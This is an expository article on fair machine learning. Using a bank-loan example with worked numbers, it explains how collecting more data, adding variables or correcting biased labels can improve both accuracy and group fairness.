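# Data collection and bias correction as routes to simultaneous gains in fairness and accuracy in machine learning

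## Why fairness and accuracy are said to conflict, and three ways data can change that

Fair machine learning is the study of predictive models whose mistakes or decisions fall unevenly on different groups of people, such as women and men or people of different races. The usual remedy is to add a constraint to the model, for instance that it must make mistakes equally often in each group, and accept some loss of accuracy. Data collection and bias correction change the data instead. The developer gathers more examples, measures more about each person, or repairs faulty records, and then retrains the model. The aim is a joint gain, meaning an improvement in both accuracy and a stated measure of fairness over a stated starting model.

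Many researchers assume that making a model fairer must reduce its accuracy. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, examined how this became the default view. Most authors run or cite experiments in which one quantity falls as the other rises, then build the trade-off into their mathematics; few derive it from theory. They also write of the "cost of fairness" but hardly ever of the cost of accuracy, so fairness is what has to be justified. There is a sound argument for the default view, but it holds only under certain conditions. A loan example illustrates both the argument and those conditions.

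### A loan model and how to judge it

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. Suppose a bank wants a classifier that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay. The bank has a record of each past borrower, with variables (income, debts, payment history) and a label (repaid or defaulted). Its developers run a procedure on most of these records, the training data, to find a rule that predicts the label from the variables. They then test the rule on the remaining records, the test data. Accuracy is the share of test records whose labels the rule predicts correctly, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong.

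Say the test data cover 1,000 borrowers from two groups, where a group is a set of people who share an attribute such as sex, race or age. The results might look like this:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 600 (75%) | 120 (60%) |
| Repayers the model would refuse (false negatives) | 60 (10% of repayers) | 36 (30% of repayers) |
| Defaulters the model would approve (false positives) | 20 (10% of defaulters) | 24 (30% of defaulters) |
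| All errors | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| All approvals | 560 (70%) | 108 (54%) |

The model is wrong about 140 people, an overall error rate of 14%. The base rate is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, here 75% and 60%. An error gap is the difference between two groups in overall error rate, false negative rate or false positive rate. In this example all three gaps happen to be 20 points. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, measure discrimination by such gaps. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, here 70%.

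Other measures put a condition on the bank's decisions. Demographic parity, which some papers, including *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), call statistical parity, requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. The model fails it, with approval rates of 70% and 54%. Equal opportunity requires that truly positive people in each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. The model fails this too, since it would approve 90% of repayers in the larger group and 70% in the smaller. Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and equal false positive rates.

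The choice among these measures strongly affects what better data can do. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they found demographic parity flawed. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. They warned that this can happen unintentionally when the bank has little training data on one group. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, describe the extreme case, in which half of each group is qualified and an employer satisfies demographic parity by hiring every qualified candidate from one group and every unqualified candidate from the other. Demographic parity also rules out the perfect model whenever base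 rates differ. A loan model that made no mistakes would approve 75% of one group and 60% of the other, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds. Equalized odds also becomes easier to meet as accuracy rises.

A score is calibrated if, within each group, the predicted chance of repaying matches the share of people who repay, so that about 70% of those given a 70% chance do repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, calibrated scores cannot also have equal errors in both groups, meaning that repayers have the same average score in each group and so do defaulters.

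### The frontier

If 100 loan applicants have identical recorded variables and 70 of them will repay, no rule that uses only those variables can tell them apart. Approving all 100 produces 30 mistakes, refusing all of them produces 70, and choosing by lottery produces a number in between on average. The Bayes-optimal classifier makes the better choice for every such group, so it makes the fewest errors possible given the variables the bank measured.

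Now add a fairness constraint. It forbids some rules and creates no new ones. If H is the set of all possible rules and F is the smaller set that satisfies the constraint, then

lowest error in F ≥ lowest error in H,

because every rule in F was already available in H. So if the data are fixed and correct, and the model already makes the fewest errors they permit, a fairness constraint can lower accuracy or leave it where it was. It cannot raise it.

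Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, plot each possible rule as a point, with one group's error rate on each axis. One rule dominates another if it has lower error rates for both groups and a smaller gap between those rates. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of rules that no other rule dominates, given fixed data. Cooper and Abrams explain such curves with the example of a company that divides a fixed amount of steel between cars and planes. A company on the curve can make more cars only by making fewer planes, while one below it is wasting steel.

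If the bank may use group membership as a variable, it can set its rule for each group separately. Liang and colleagues show that the frontier is then a straight line along which the worse-off group already has its lowest achievable error. Suppose the lowest error rates the bank's data allow are 10% for the larger group and 30% for the smaller. The line then runs from (10%, 30%) to (30%, 30%), and the bank can narrow the gap only by making predictions worse for the larger group. At the far end, the model misjudges 160 more people in the larger group, and nobody in the smaller group is better off. This is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies the term to machine learning in a moral case against the practice, which it traces to the habit of measuring fairness only as a gap. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic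 Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) gives the example of a method that picks a separate approval threshold for each group. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off group, yet the audit could still record a fairness improvement.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions based on race or sex, and that it is commonly read as also ruling out a different model for each group. US lenders therefore generally have to use one rule for everyone. A rule that suits one group may suit the other badly, so there can be a real trade-off in which lowering the smaller group's error raises the larger group's.

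A bank could instead obtain new data and use them to cut the smaller group's error rate from 30% to 15% while the larger group's stays at 10%. Overall error would fall from 14% to 11% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15) and the gap between the groups from 20 points to 5, a combination that no point on the old frontier offers.

### Three assumptions, three routes

Anyone who treats the frontier as a fixed limit assumes that the model already extracts all it can from the data, that the bank can measure nothing more about its applicants, and that the labels are correct and the sample is representative. Chen and colleagues state the first two assumptions explicitly, arguing that giving up accuracy for fairness makes sense only if the model is close to Bayes-optimal and nobody can measure more predictive variables.

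A model can lie below the frontier because its developers had too few examples. Fallah and colleagues, working mainly with linear models, show that a model fitted to a limited sample falls short of the frontier point its developers were aiming for, and that the shortfall can be very uneven across groups. Even when the overall loss is slight, one group's error may rise while the other's falls. In their example, a lender knows the characteristics of many applicants but has repayment outcomes for relatively few borrowers, and fewer in some groups than in others. The remedy is more examples, and because the model is still below the frontier, accuracy and fairness need not compete. It is hard to know how much a model can improve, because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, the Bayes-optimal classifier is usually unavailable in practice, so nobody can directly measure a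 model's distance from it.

More variables move the frontier itself. Suppose the bank also learns which of the 100 look-alike applicants pay rent on time. Of the 60 who do, 57 repay their loans, as do 13 of the 40 who don't. Approving the 60 and refusing the 40 gives 16 mistakes (3 defaulters approved and 13 repayers refused), down from 30 under the best rule without rent records. This helps fairness most when the old variables worked badly for one group in particular. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) attributes the trade-off to this problem. The available variables are noisier measurements for the disadvantaged group, so its repayers and defaulters look more alike on paper. The paper derives a condition under which extra variables separate the two better. But a new variable can also widen the gap between groups if it mainly helps the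 group that already has the lower error. If rent records cut the larger group's error to 6% and did nothing for the smaller group, overall error would fall to 10.8% and the gap would grow to 24 points.

The remaining possibility is that the labels or the sample are faulty, so the bank has drawn its frontier in the wrong place. Cooper and Abrams give the example of redlining, the practice by which US lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. This is label bias, in which recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in one direction, for one group. Suppose the bank's files wrongly list 20 of the smaller group's 120 repayers as defaulters. Measured against those files, a flawless model would score 90% in that group, and a model that copied every mistake would score 100%. The better model would look worse, and the bank would see a trade-off between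 fairness and accuracy that did not exist. The sample can also mislead the bank, either because a group appears less often in the training data than in the population (under-representation) or because the bank has outcomes only for people it once chose to lend to (selective labels). The remedy is to correct the labels, or to collect or reweight examples until they match the population.

How much correcting the data reduces the conflict between fairness and accuracy depends on what counts as correct data. Dutta and colleagues prove that when a fair classifier loses accuracy on biased data, there are always ideal data on which the same classifier is both fair and optimal, but the actual population need not resemble those data. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) measures accuracy in a hypothetical world in which race or sex has no causal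 effect on credit risk, directly or through things like debt. Base rates are then equal by construction, so fairness and accuracy agree and Kleinberg's conflict disappears. The paper justifies equal base rates by explicitly presuming that real differences come entirely from past discrimination and faulty data collection. A bank that corrects a recording mistake will predict repayment better. If it also removes the effects of real poverty, which is often a product of discrimination, its forecasts of who will repay this year will probably get worse, whatever the moral case for doing so.

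### What "both improved" can mean

A simultaneous gain in fairness and accuracy can mean three different results. In the first, overall error and the gap between groups both shrink, but one group does worse. If retraining moves the two error rates from 10% and 30% to 11% and 20%, overall error falls to 12.8% and the gap to 9 points, but the model misjudges eight more people in the larger group. The second, stricter result is that every group does better, or at least that none does worse. Error rates of 10% and 15% meet the weaker form, since the larger group's rate is unchanged. In the third, every group improves but the gap widens. Error rates of 5% and 27% bring overall error down to 9.4% and raise worst-group accuracy from 70% to 73%, but the gap grows from 20 to 22 points. Whether this counts as a joint gain depends on the fairness measure, so any claim of one has to specify the measure.

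Apparent joint gains in fairness and accuracy mislead most often when they are measured against a weak baseline. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks built from US census surveys. Some models with fairness constraints had higher test accuracy than the ordinary ones, which looks like a joint gain from the constraint alone. One likely reason is that some fairness methods use far more computing; one took about ten times as long to train. To compare the models equally, Cruz and Hardt removed the constraint from each one by resetting each group's decision threshold purely for accuracy. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted only its thresholds to reach each level of fairness, and it matched or beat all the others. The apparent gains had come from better underlying predictions. The study used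 only tabular data, so this result may not hold for images or text.

More recent work also shows that the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy depends on which model is used for comparison. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built a general-purpose model for tables and trained it to ignore traces of group membership. It was fairer and often more accurate than logistic regression, an older and simpler method. Compared with the strongest unconstrained model of its own kind, it was 32–75% fairer, depending on the measure, and 2–11% less accurate.

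A gain over a weak baseline can matter, though, if that baseline is in real use. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, worried that the simple models in one of their property tax experiments were too far below the frontier to prove much, so they also measured gains against the valuations that US counties use to set tax bills. They consider these valuations the relevant baseline for policy, but accept that counties already close to the frontier might still face a trade-off.

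## Theory: what more examples and more variables do to group error gaps

Two loan models can have the same error gap between groups but require different data to close it. One bank may have too few records on the smaller group, while another may have thousands but measure nothing that separates the group's members who repay from those who default. To tell such cases apart, Chen and colleagues split each group's error into three parts, each with its own remedy.

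### Noise, model bias and variance

Suppose the bank could repeat its data collection many times, each time drawing the same number of borrowers from the same population and training a new model. For any one applicant, most of these models would make the same prediction, though some might differ. Noise is the chance that even the Bayes-optimal prediction is wrong, as it is for 30 of the 100 look-alike applicants. Model bias is the error that occurs when the majority prediction differs from the Bayes-optimal one. The usual cause is a model too simple for the pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and more examples do not fix it. Variance is the error that occurs when a single model differs from the majority because of the particular sample it was trained on.

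Averaging each part over the people in a group gives N, B and V for that group, and their sum is the group's expected error. Subtracting one group's sum from the other's gives the gap:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The loan model had error rates of 10% and 30%. Suppose for now that these rates are sums of the following parts.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Difference | Remedy |
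|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6% | 12% | 6 points | New variables |
| Model bias | 1% | 6% | 5 points | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 3% | 12% | 9 points | More examples |
| Total error | 10% | 30% | 20 points | |

With unlimited examples, the errors would fall to 7% and 18%, and the gap to 11 points. A more flexible model could remove another 5 points, but flexible models tend to have more variance, so the bank would probably need more examples too. The last 6 points come from noise, which only new variables can reduce.

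The formula also shows why Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 holds: if noise is unequal between two groups, no model can have a zero expected gap unless its developers add error or obtain new information. For the three differences to sum to zero, a difference in model bias or variance has to offset the difference in noise, so at least one group must have some model bias or variance. The Bayes-optimal classifier has neither, so the model with no gap makes errors that were avoidable with the available variables. In the loan example, a bank with unlimited examples, a flexible model and no new variables could remove the last 6 points only by doubling the larger group's error from 6% to 12%. According to Chen and colleagues, most fairness constraints offset a difference in noise this way, for example by deciding some cases in one group at random.

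Differences with opposite signs can also cancel. Suppose the larger group has 12% noise and 1% variance, the smaller group has 5% noise and 9% variance, and neither has any model bias. The errors are 13% and 14%, so the gap is only one point. Unlimited examples would reduce the errors to 12% and 5%. Both groups gain, but the gap grows to 7 points and the larger group now has the higher error. Cancellation is one way that more data can improve overall accuracy while worsening group disparities. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), a study of adding training data from other hospitals, cites census experiments by Ding and colleagues that found this pattern.

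The parts add up exactly only for squared error, the usual measure for numerical predictions. When each prediction is simply right or wrong, Chen and colleagues have to weight noise and variance by how the model behaves. Suppose the bank's procedure approves the look-alike applicants in 80% of possible training sets and refuses them in the rest. Approving them is wrong 30% of the time and refusing them is wrong 70% of the time, so the expected error is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. The decomposition assigns 20 points of this to variance and only 18 to noise, because some of the applicants refused in the other 20% of training sets would have defaulted. Removing the variance therefore lowers the error by only 8 points, to 30%, because the noise term rises to its full value. For accuracy, then, the table is a good guide to which remedy to try but gives only a rough idea of how much the error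 will fall.

### Learning curves

Variance falls with sample size in a fairly predictable way. Chen and colleagues assume that, once a sample is large enough, each group's error follows an inverse power law in n_g, the number of examples from that group:

error of group g ≈ α_g n_g^(−β_g) + δ_g.

α_g scales the error from a limited sample, β_g sets how fast that error shrinks as the sample grows, and δ_g is a floor set by noise and any remaining model bias. If β_g is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the first term. Researchers have observed curves of this shape for neural networks and several older methods.

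As examples accumulate, the gap tends towards the difference between the two floors. The bank can estimate this limit before paying for new records by training on subsets of its existing records, fitting the curve and extrapolating. When Chen and colleagues did this for a model that predicts income, the gaps between men and women settled at about 4 points for false negatives and 8 for false positives. Such forecasts hold only if the new examples come from the same population as the old ones. They are also least reliable for the floor, which matters most here, because the first term dominates the curve at practical sample sizes.

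### Whom to sample when the budget is limited

A bank that can afford only so many new records has to choose whose records to buy. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extend the learning curve so that a group can also benefit from other people's data:

loss of group g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g.

Loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions, and n is the total number of examples. The first term depends on the group's own examples and the second on everyone's. If the bank trains a separate model for each group, τ_g is zero because the model doesn't use other groups' records. If group membership has no bearing on repayment and the model reflects this, σ_g is zero and it makes no difference whose records the bank collects. Most cases lie between these two. Rolf and colleagues describe a linear model in which income affects both groups' outcomes equally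 but one group starts from a higher baseline. Everyone's records help estimate the effect of income, but only a group's own records help estimate its baseline.

Now fix n and look for the allocation, meaning the share of examples from each group, that gives the lowest average loss over the whole population. Each extra example from a group helps less than the one before, so the best allocation is the point where one more example would help equally whichever group it came from. The second and third terms drop out because they do not depend on the allocation. If γ_g is group g's share of the population, and p is the same for all groups, the best share of examples is

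share of group g ∝ (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

The exponent is below one, so it shrinks differences in group size. If σ² is equal across groups, a minority should make up a larger share of the training data than of the population, even when the developer cares only about overall accuracy.

Suppose the smaller group is 10% of the population, p and both values of σ² are 1, and τ and δ are zero. Each group's loss is then one divided by its number of examples. The best shares are proportional to √0.1 and √0.9, or 25% and 75%.

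| Examples (smaller / larger group) | Smaller group's loss | Larger group's loss | Population loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 900 | 0.0100 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 | 0.0089 |
| 250 / 750 | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 | 0.0027 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0 |
| 115 / 1,035 | 0.0087 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 | 0.0077 |
| 250 / 900 | 0.0040 | 0.0011 | 0.0014 | 0.0029 |

Moving from a sample that mirrors the population (100/900) to the best allocation (250/750) cuts population loss by a fifth and the gap by more than two thirds, though the larger group's loss rises slightly, from 0.00111 to 0.00133. Taking more than 250 examples from the smaller group narrows the gap further but raises population loss. An equal split closes the gap completely, but its population loss is no better than that of the bank's original sample.

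The last two rows add 150 examples and remove none. The gap barely changes if the new examples are spread in proportion to the population. If all 150 come from the smaller group, population loss and the gap both fall sharply, and the larger group is no worse off. So whether the joint gain makes anyone worse off depends on whether the smaller group's new records replace other people's or add to them.

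This result follows from the scaling law. With a common p and a sample that mirrors the population, one more example from a group lowers population loss by p/n times the part of that group's loss caused by its own shortage of data. New data therefore improve overall accuracy most when they come from the group that most lacks data. At 100/900, the smaller group's loss is nine times the larger group's, so an extra example from it improves overall accuracy nine times as much.

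The link can break when a group has the larger error because its floor is high, not because it has the larger shortage of data. Extra examples from that group then do little for accuracy or for the gap. Suppose the smaller group's floor in the example above is 0.05 and the larger group's is still zero. With 1,000 examples, the only way to equalise the losses is to take about 980 from the smaller group and 20 from the larger. Both losses are then about 0.051, whereas the 250/750 split gives a population loss of 0.0066. This is another instance of Proposition 1, since the losses are equalised by giving the larger group too little data.

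The other is a difference in σ². If the smaller group's outcomes were much easier to learn, with σ² below a ninth of the larger group's, the best allocation would give it less than its 10% share. With several groups, the formula can also increase the share of a fairly large one. In Rolf and colleagues' example, where the population shares are 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%, the formula gives the two tiny groups about 6% of the examples each and raises the 30% group to about 35%, with all of the increases taken from the largest group. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) calculates which change in group sizes should most improve the worst-served groups, and it also finds that the best change does not always move the groups towards equal size. On an image benchmark, its method had higher average and worst-group accuracy than a scaling-law method that had to train several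 extra models to find each step.

Instead of paying to collect new records, the bank could reweight its data by counting each of its 100 minority examples 2.5 times. This changes the balance between groups without adding information, and it makes the model more sensitive to which 100 people were sampled. Rolf and colleagues prove that when the weights are making up for a poor allocation of examples across groups, a better allocation with matching weights estimates the same weighted loss with less variance.

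Rolf and colleagues found that the scaling law's fitted curves followed the general trends, but that the exponents differed between groups, which breaks an assumption behind the allocation formula. The estimates were also unstable. In one test, they used small pilot samples of book reviews to decide how to divide a new training set of 40,000 reviews between two genres, and the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% over ten pilot samples. Rolf and colleagues warn against treating the fitted numbers as prescriptions. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) fitted the same law to fine-tuned models, which are first trained on other data and then adjusted. Some groups, such as those defined by gender in a medical dataset called MIMIC, did not improve as their share grew, which left no clear curve to fit. The law is probably most useful for showing which direction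 to shift the mix of groups, and a bank could check that direction by buying a modest batch of records and retraining.

### When one model has to serve everyone

Rolf and colleagues' argument for oversampling depends on each group's loss falling mainly as examples from that group are added. Fallah and colleagues analyse a case where this fails, with one linear model serving two groups whose outcomes follow different patterns. The best shared model is a compromise between the models that would suit each group. The developer weights one group's errors by λ and the other's by 1 − λ.

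Suppose the bank already knows the characteristics of all its applicants and lacks only repayment outcomes. Fallah and colleagues find that each group's share of the sample should then be proportional to the product of its weight, the noise in its outcomes and a measure of how widely its characteristics vary. If noise and spread are equal across groups and the weights match population shares of 10% and 90%, the best sample of 1,000 has 100 people from the smaller group and 900 from the larger. Rolf's formula gave 250 and 750. The answers differ because a mistake about the smaller group's pattern shifts the compromise by only a tenth of the mistake's size, so more data on that pattern help less. Moving to 250 and 750 would raise the estimation loss, the extra error from having a limited sample, by about 12%.

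Collecting more records would not narrow the gap when the two groups' characteristics have the same spread, because the estimation loss then raises both groups' expected error by the same amount, even if one group supplied far fewer records. The gap comes from the compromise of using one model for both groups and from any difference in noise. In Chen's terms the compromise is model bias, and a bank that must use one model needs a more flexible one or new variables to reduce it.

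Oversampling becomes worthwhile again if the bank also has to learn its applicants' characteristics from the sample. This adds a second source of error, which grows with the difference between the groups' patterns and is smallest when the sample is evenly split. In simulations, the best sample was close to the proportions set by the weights when the groups had similar patterns, and moved towards an even split as they grew more different. These results are averages over possible samples. In any one large sample, each group has nearly an even chance of doing better under the estimated model than under the ideal compromise, although the two groups cannot both do better at once.

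### What a new variable adds

More examples bring each group closer to its floor, and a new variable can lower the floor. Dutta and colleagues describe how much with a quantity they call separability, meaning how different the positive and negative members of a group look in the recorded variables. They measure it by Chernoff information. If P₀(x) is the share of a group's negative members with recorded value x, and P₁(x) is the same for its positive members, then

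C(P₀, P₁) = −min over u between 0 and 1 of log Σₓ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u.

If the two distributions are identical, the sum is 1 for every u and C is 0, so the variables do not help predict the outcome. The less the distributions overlap, the larger C becomes. When half the group is positive, the best classifier's error is at most e^(−C).

Their example is an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every category. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people 4. In the disadvantaged group the averages are 1 and 4. Chernoff information is 2 for the first group and 9/8 for the second. Taking half of each group as qualified, the best pass marks are 2 and 2.5, and the corresponding error rates are 2.3% and 6.7%. (The ceilings e^(−C) are 14% and 32%, so the measure ranks the groups correctly but is a poor estimate of their actual error.)

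The most accurate pass marks violate equal opportunity, since 6.7% of qualified people in the disadvantaged group fail, compared with 2.3% in the other group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 equalises these rates, but 15.9% of its unqualified people then pass and its overall error rises to 9.1%. Dutta and colleagues prove that this conflict between equal opportunity and accuracy arises if and only if the two groups have unequal Chernoff information.

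Suppose the disadvantaged group also takes a second test, on which its qualified members score one point higher on average than its unqualified members. Chernoff information rises from 9/8 to 5/4. The group's lowest achievable error falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, and its error under equal opportunity falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. Equal opportunity therefore raises the group's error by 1.6 percentage points, down from 2.4 with one test. The second test is weak, and it reduces the conflict between fairness and accuracy without removing it.

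A new variable raises a group's Chernoff information if and only if it adds information about the outcome beyond what the old variables provide. A debt-to-income ratio adds nothing for a bank that already records debt and income, while rent payments may well add something. But higher separability does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose a new variable splits the 100 look-alike applicants into 50 who have an 80% chance of repaying and 50 who have a 60% chance. The bank's best decision is still to approve all 100, and 30 still default.

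The condition applies to each group separately, so the gap can widen even when a new variable helps both groups. Suppose both groups take the second test, and qualified people outscore unqualified people on it by three points in the advantaged group but by only one point in the disadvantaged group. The advantaged group's error rate falls from 2.3% to 0.6%, and the disadvantaged group's falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. If the advantaged group is 80% of the population, total error drops from 3.2% to 1.6%, while the gap grows from 4.4 to 5.1 percentage points. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) reports experiments that removed variables from linear models one after another, and in every dataset but one the removals affected the groups differently.

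New variables also have a drawback that Dutta and colleagues leave out because their analysis assumes unlimited examples. Each variable gives the model another quantity to estimate, which adds error when examples are limited. In ordinary linear regression with a separate model per group, ten extra variables add roughly 10/n_g times the noise variance to a group's squared error, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. That is about 10% of the noise variance for a group with 100 examples and about 1% for one with 900. Adding several weak variables could therefore increase the smaller group's error unless the bank also collects more examples.

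To find useful variables, Chen and colleagues suggest sorting people into clusters, such as occupations or types of illness, and looking for the clusters with the largest error gaps. If people within a cluster have similar recorded data but different outcomes, the data probably lack a variable that matters there. Developers can then measure candidate variables on a small sample before collecting them for everyone.

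The exam also illustrates Dutta and colleagues' "ideal" data. One such set changes only the average score of unqualified people in the disadvantaged group, from 1 to 0. A pass mark of 2 is then the most accurate for both groups, with 2.3% errors in each, and it satisfies equal opportunity. The same pass mark lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on the recorded scores but does not lower it on the ideal ones. Whether it avoids that loss in practice depends on whether the recorded scores were right. If the exam inflated the scores of unqualified people in the disadvantaged group, the ideal data describe them better and the bank should fix the exam. If the scores were right, 15.9% of the unqualified people in that group will still pass. Many different sets of ideal data would make the fair classifier optimal, so Dutta and colleagues propose choosing the one closest to the recorded data.

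### Measuring how far a model is from the frontier

To choose between these remedies, a bank needs to know which part of its error it can still remove. Variance is the easiest part to measure. The bank retrains its model on many random resamples of its records and counts how often the predictions change. Noise is much harder to measure because, as Chen and colleagues point out, no estimate of it is guaranteed to approach the true value as the sample grows without assumptions about the data. When they applied three standard methods to the same income data, they got upper limits of 29%, 19% and 4% for the noise among men.

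Fallah and colleagues bound the distance to the frontier for their linear models. With high probability, the error rates of the estimated models differ from those of the best possible ones by at most a constant times the sum of √(d/n_g) over the two groups, plus smaller terms, where d is the number of variables and n_g is the number of examples from group g. The bound holds for every choice of λ at once, so a bank can look at all the fitted models before deciding how to weigh the groups. Four times as much data from both groups halves the bound, while extra data from only one group soon stops helping. But the constant depends on the noise and on how much the groups' patterns differ, which the bank doesn't know, so the bound gives no figure for a particular model.

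*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best accuracy achievable at each level of unfairness. The method needs each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability that the person's outcome is positive. If four applicants have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the most accurate rule approves the first two, and its expected error rate is the average of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 25%. To meet a fairness requirement, the method raises the approval threshold above 0.5 for one group, lowers it below 0.5 for the other, and searches for the shift that brings unfairness to the desired level. Repeating this for many levels traces the frontier for demographic parity or equal opportunity, and a bank can compare its model with that curve.

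Sharma and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known probabilities, photographs that several people had labelled, and census income data. Their curve estimates the lowest possible error at each level of unfairness and, as expected, it was lower than the error of almost all the fair training methods they compared it with. The exception was a method that computes an optimistic limit for demographic parity, which real classifiers may be unable to reach.

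The method's guarantees assume exact probabilities, which are hard to get for lending. When several people label one photograph, the share who agree can serve as a soft label, but a borrower repays or defaults only once. The bank has to estimate the probabilities with a model, as Sharma and colleagues did for the census data. If that model misses a pattern in the smaller group, the estimated frontier will not reflect it, and a poor model may look close to the best possible. The method also lets each group have its own threshold, which US lenders generally cannot do, so they may be unable to close some of the measured distance to the frontier. The frontier also describes only the variables already in use, so a model on it could still gain a great deal from rent records.

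A simpler question is whether anyone could have built a fairer model that was just as accurate. US discrimination law calls such a model a less discriminatory alternative. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes an existing test for this, based on scaling laws. It requires test data, a small part of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data. An outside auditor could plausibly obtain all of these and would not need to know the Bayes-optimal classifier.

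All these estimates also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, so label bias in a bank's data would distort the estimated frontier.

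## Theory: learning an accurate rule from biased training data

If a bank's records are wrong about one group, collecting more records of the same kind only reinforces the model's errors. Finding and correcting the faulty records years later is often impossible. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, training on the biased records with a fairness constraint produces the same rule as ordinary training on correct records.

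A constraint still cannot improve the best achievable fit to the records, but when the records are biased, a rule that fits them less closely can make better predictions about real applicants.

### A model of biased records

Blum and Stangl's model has two groups, A and B, with B making up a share r of the population. Each group has its own Bayes-optimal rule for the variables the bank records, and each rule approves the same share p of its group. Everyone has the same probability η of a true outcome that differs from what their group's rule predicts, so both rules have an error rate of η and the groups have equal base rates.

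The bias affects only group B and takes one of two forms. With under-representation, each positive case stays in the records with probability β and otherwise disappears. With label bias, the records list each positive case as negative with probability ν. Neither probability depends on anything else about the person. The bank has unlimited records and may use a different rule for each group.

Suppose there are 4,000 loan applicants, with r = 1/4, p = 1/2 and η = 0.2. Of the 3,000 people in Group A, the right rule approves 1,500, of whom 1,200 repay, and refuses the other 1,500, of whom 300 would have repaid. Group B has 1,000 people, and its records depend on the type of bias.

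| Group B (repaid / defaulted) | People the right rule approves | People the right rule refuses |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 400 / 100 | 100 / 400 |
| Records if 80% of repayers are missing (β = 0.2) | 80 / 100 | 20 / 400 |
| Records if 80% of repayers are listed as defaulters (ν = 0.8) | 80 / 420 | 20 / 480 |

Ordinary training selects the rule with the fewest errors on the records. When repayers are missing from group B's records, the defaulters there outnumber the repayers even among people the right rule would approve, so the trained model refuses everyone in the group. Its true accuracy is 50% in group B and 80% in group A, or 72.5% overall.

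Testing the model on more records collected the same way would not reveal the problem. Refusing everyone matches 500 of group B's 600 records (83.3%), while the right rule matches 480 (80%). When repayers are listed as defaulters, the comparison is even more misleading, because refusing everyone matches 90% of the records and the right rule matches 56%.

### Why equal opportunity recovers the right rule

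The right rule satisfies equal opportunity because it approves 80% of repayers in both groups. This also holds on the biased records, because the 100 repayers left in group B are a random sample of the original 500, and the rule approves 80 of them.

Equal opportunity lets the model refuse everyone in group B only if it also refuses everyone in group A. Refusing everyone produces 1,600 recorded errors (1,500 in A and 100 in B), approving everyone produces 2,000, and the right rule produces 720 (600 in A and 120 in B). Blum and Stangl prove that one of these three rules always has the fewest recorded errors among those that satisfy equal opportunity, so the right rule is the best choice here. True accuracy rises from 72.5% to 80% overall and from 50% to 80% in group B, and nobody in group A is worse off.

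For missing positive cases, the right rule beats refusing everyone if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

The first term measures how far repayers outnumber defaulters among the people in A whom the right rule approves. The second does the same for B, using the biased records, and can be negative. Here the sum is 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44. Multiplying it by p and by the 4,000 applicants gives 880, the difference between 1,600 errors and 720. Label bias of strength ν replaces β with 1 − 2ν, which lowers the sum in the example to 0.28, so it is still positive. A similar condition rules out approving everyone. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, the conditions hold however strong either bias is, as long as some of B's positive cases remain in the data as positives.

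Equal opportunity can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the two groups are the same size, the noise is 40%, and 80% of B's repayers are again missing. The sum is now −0.04, and the constrained model refuses everyone. Its true accuracy is 50%, compared with 55% for ordinary training and 60% for the right rule. It satisfies equal opportunity only because it approves no repayers in either group. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so a bank just outside them cannot recover the right rule with this constraint.

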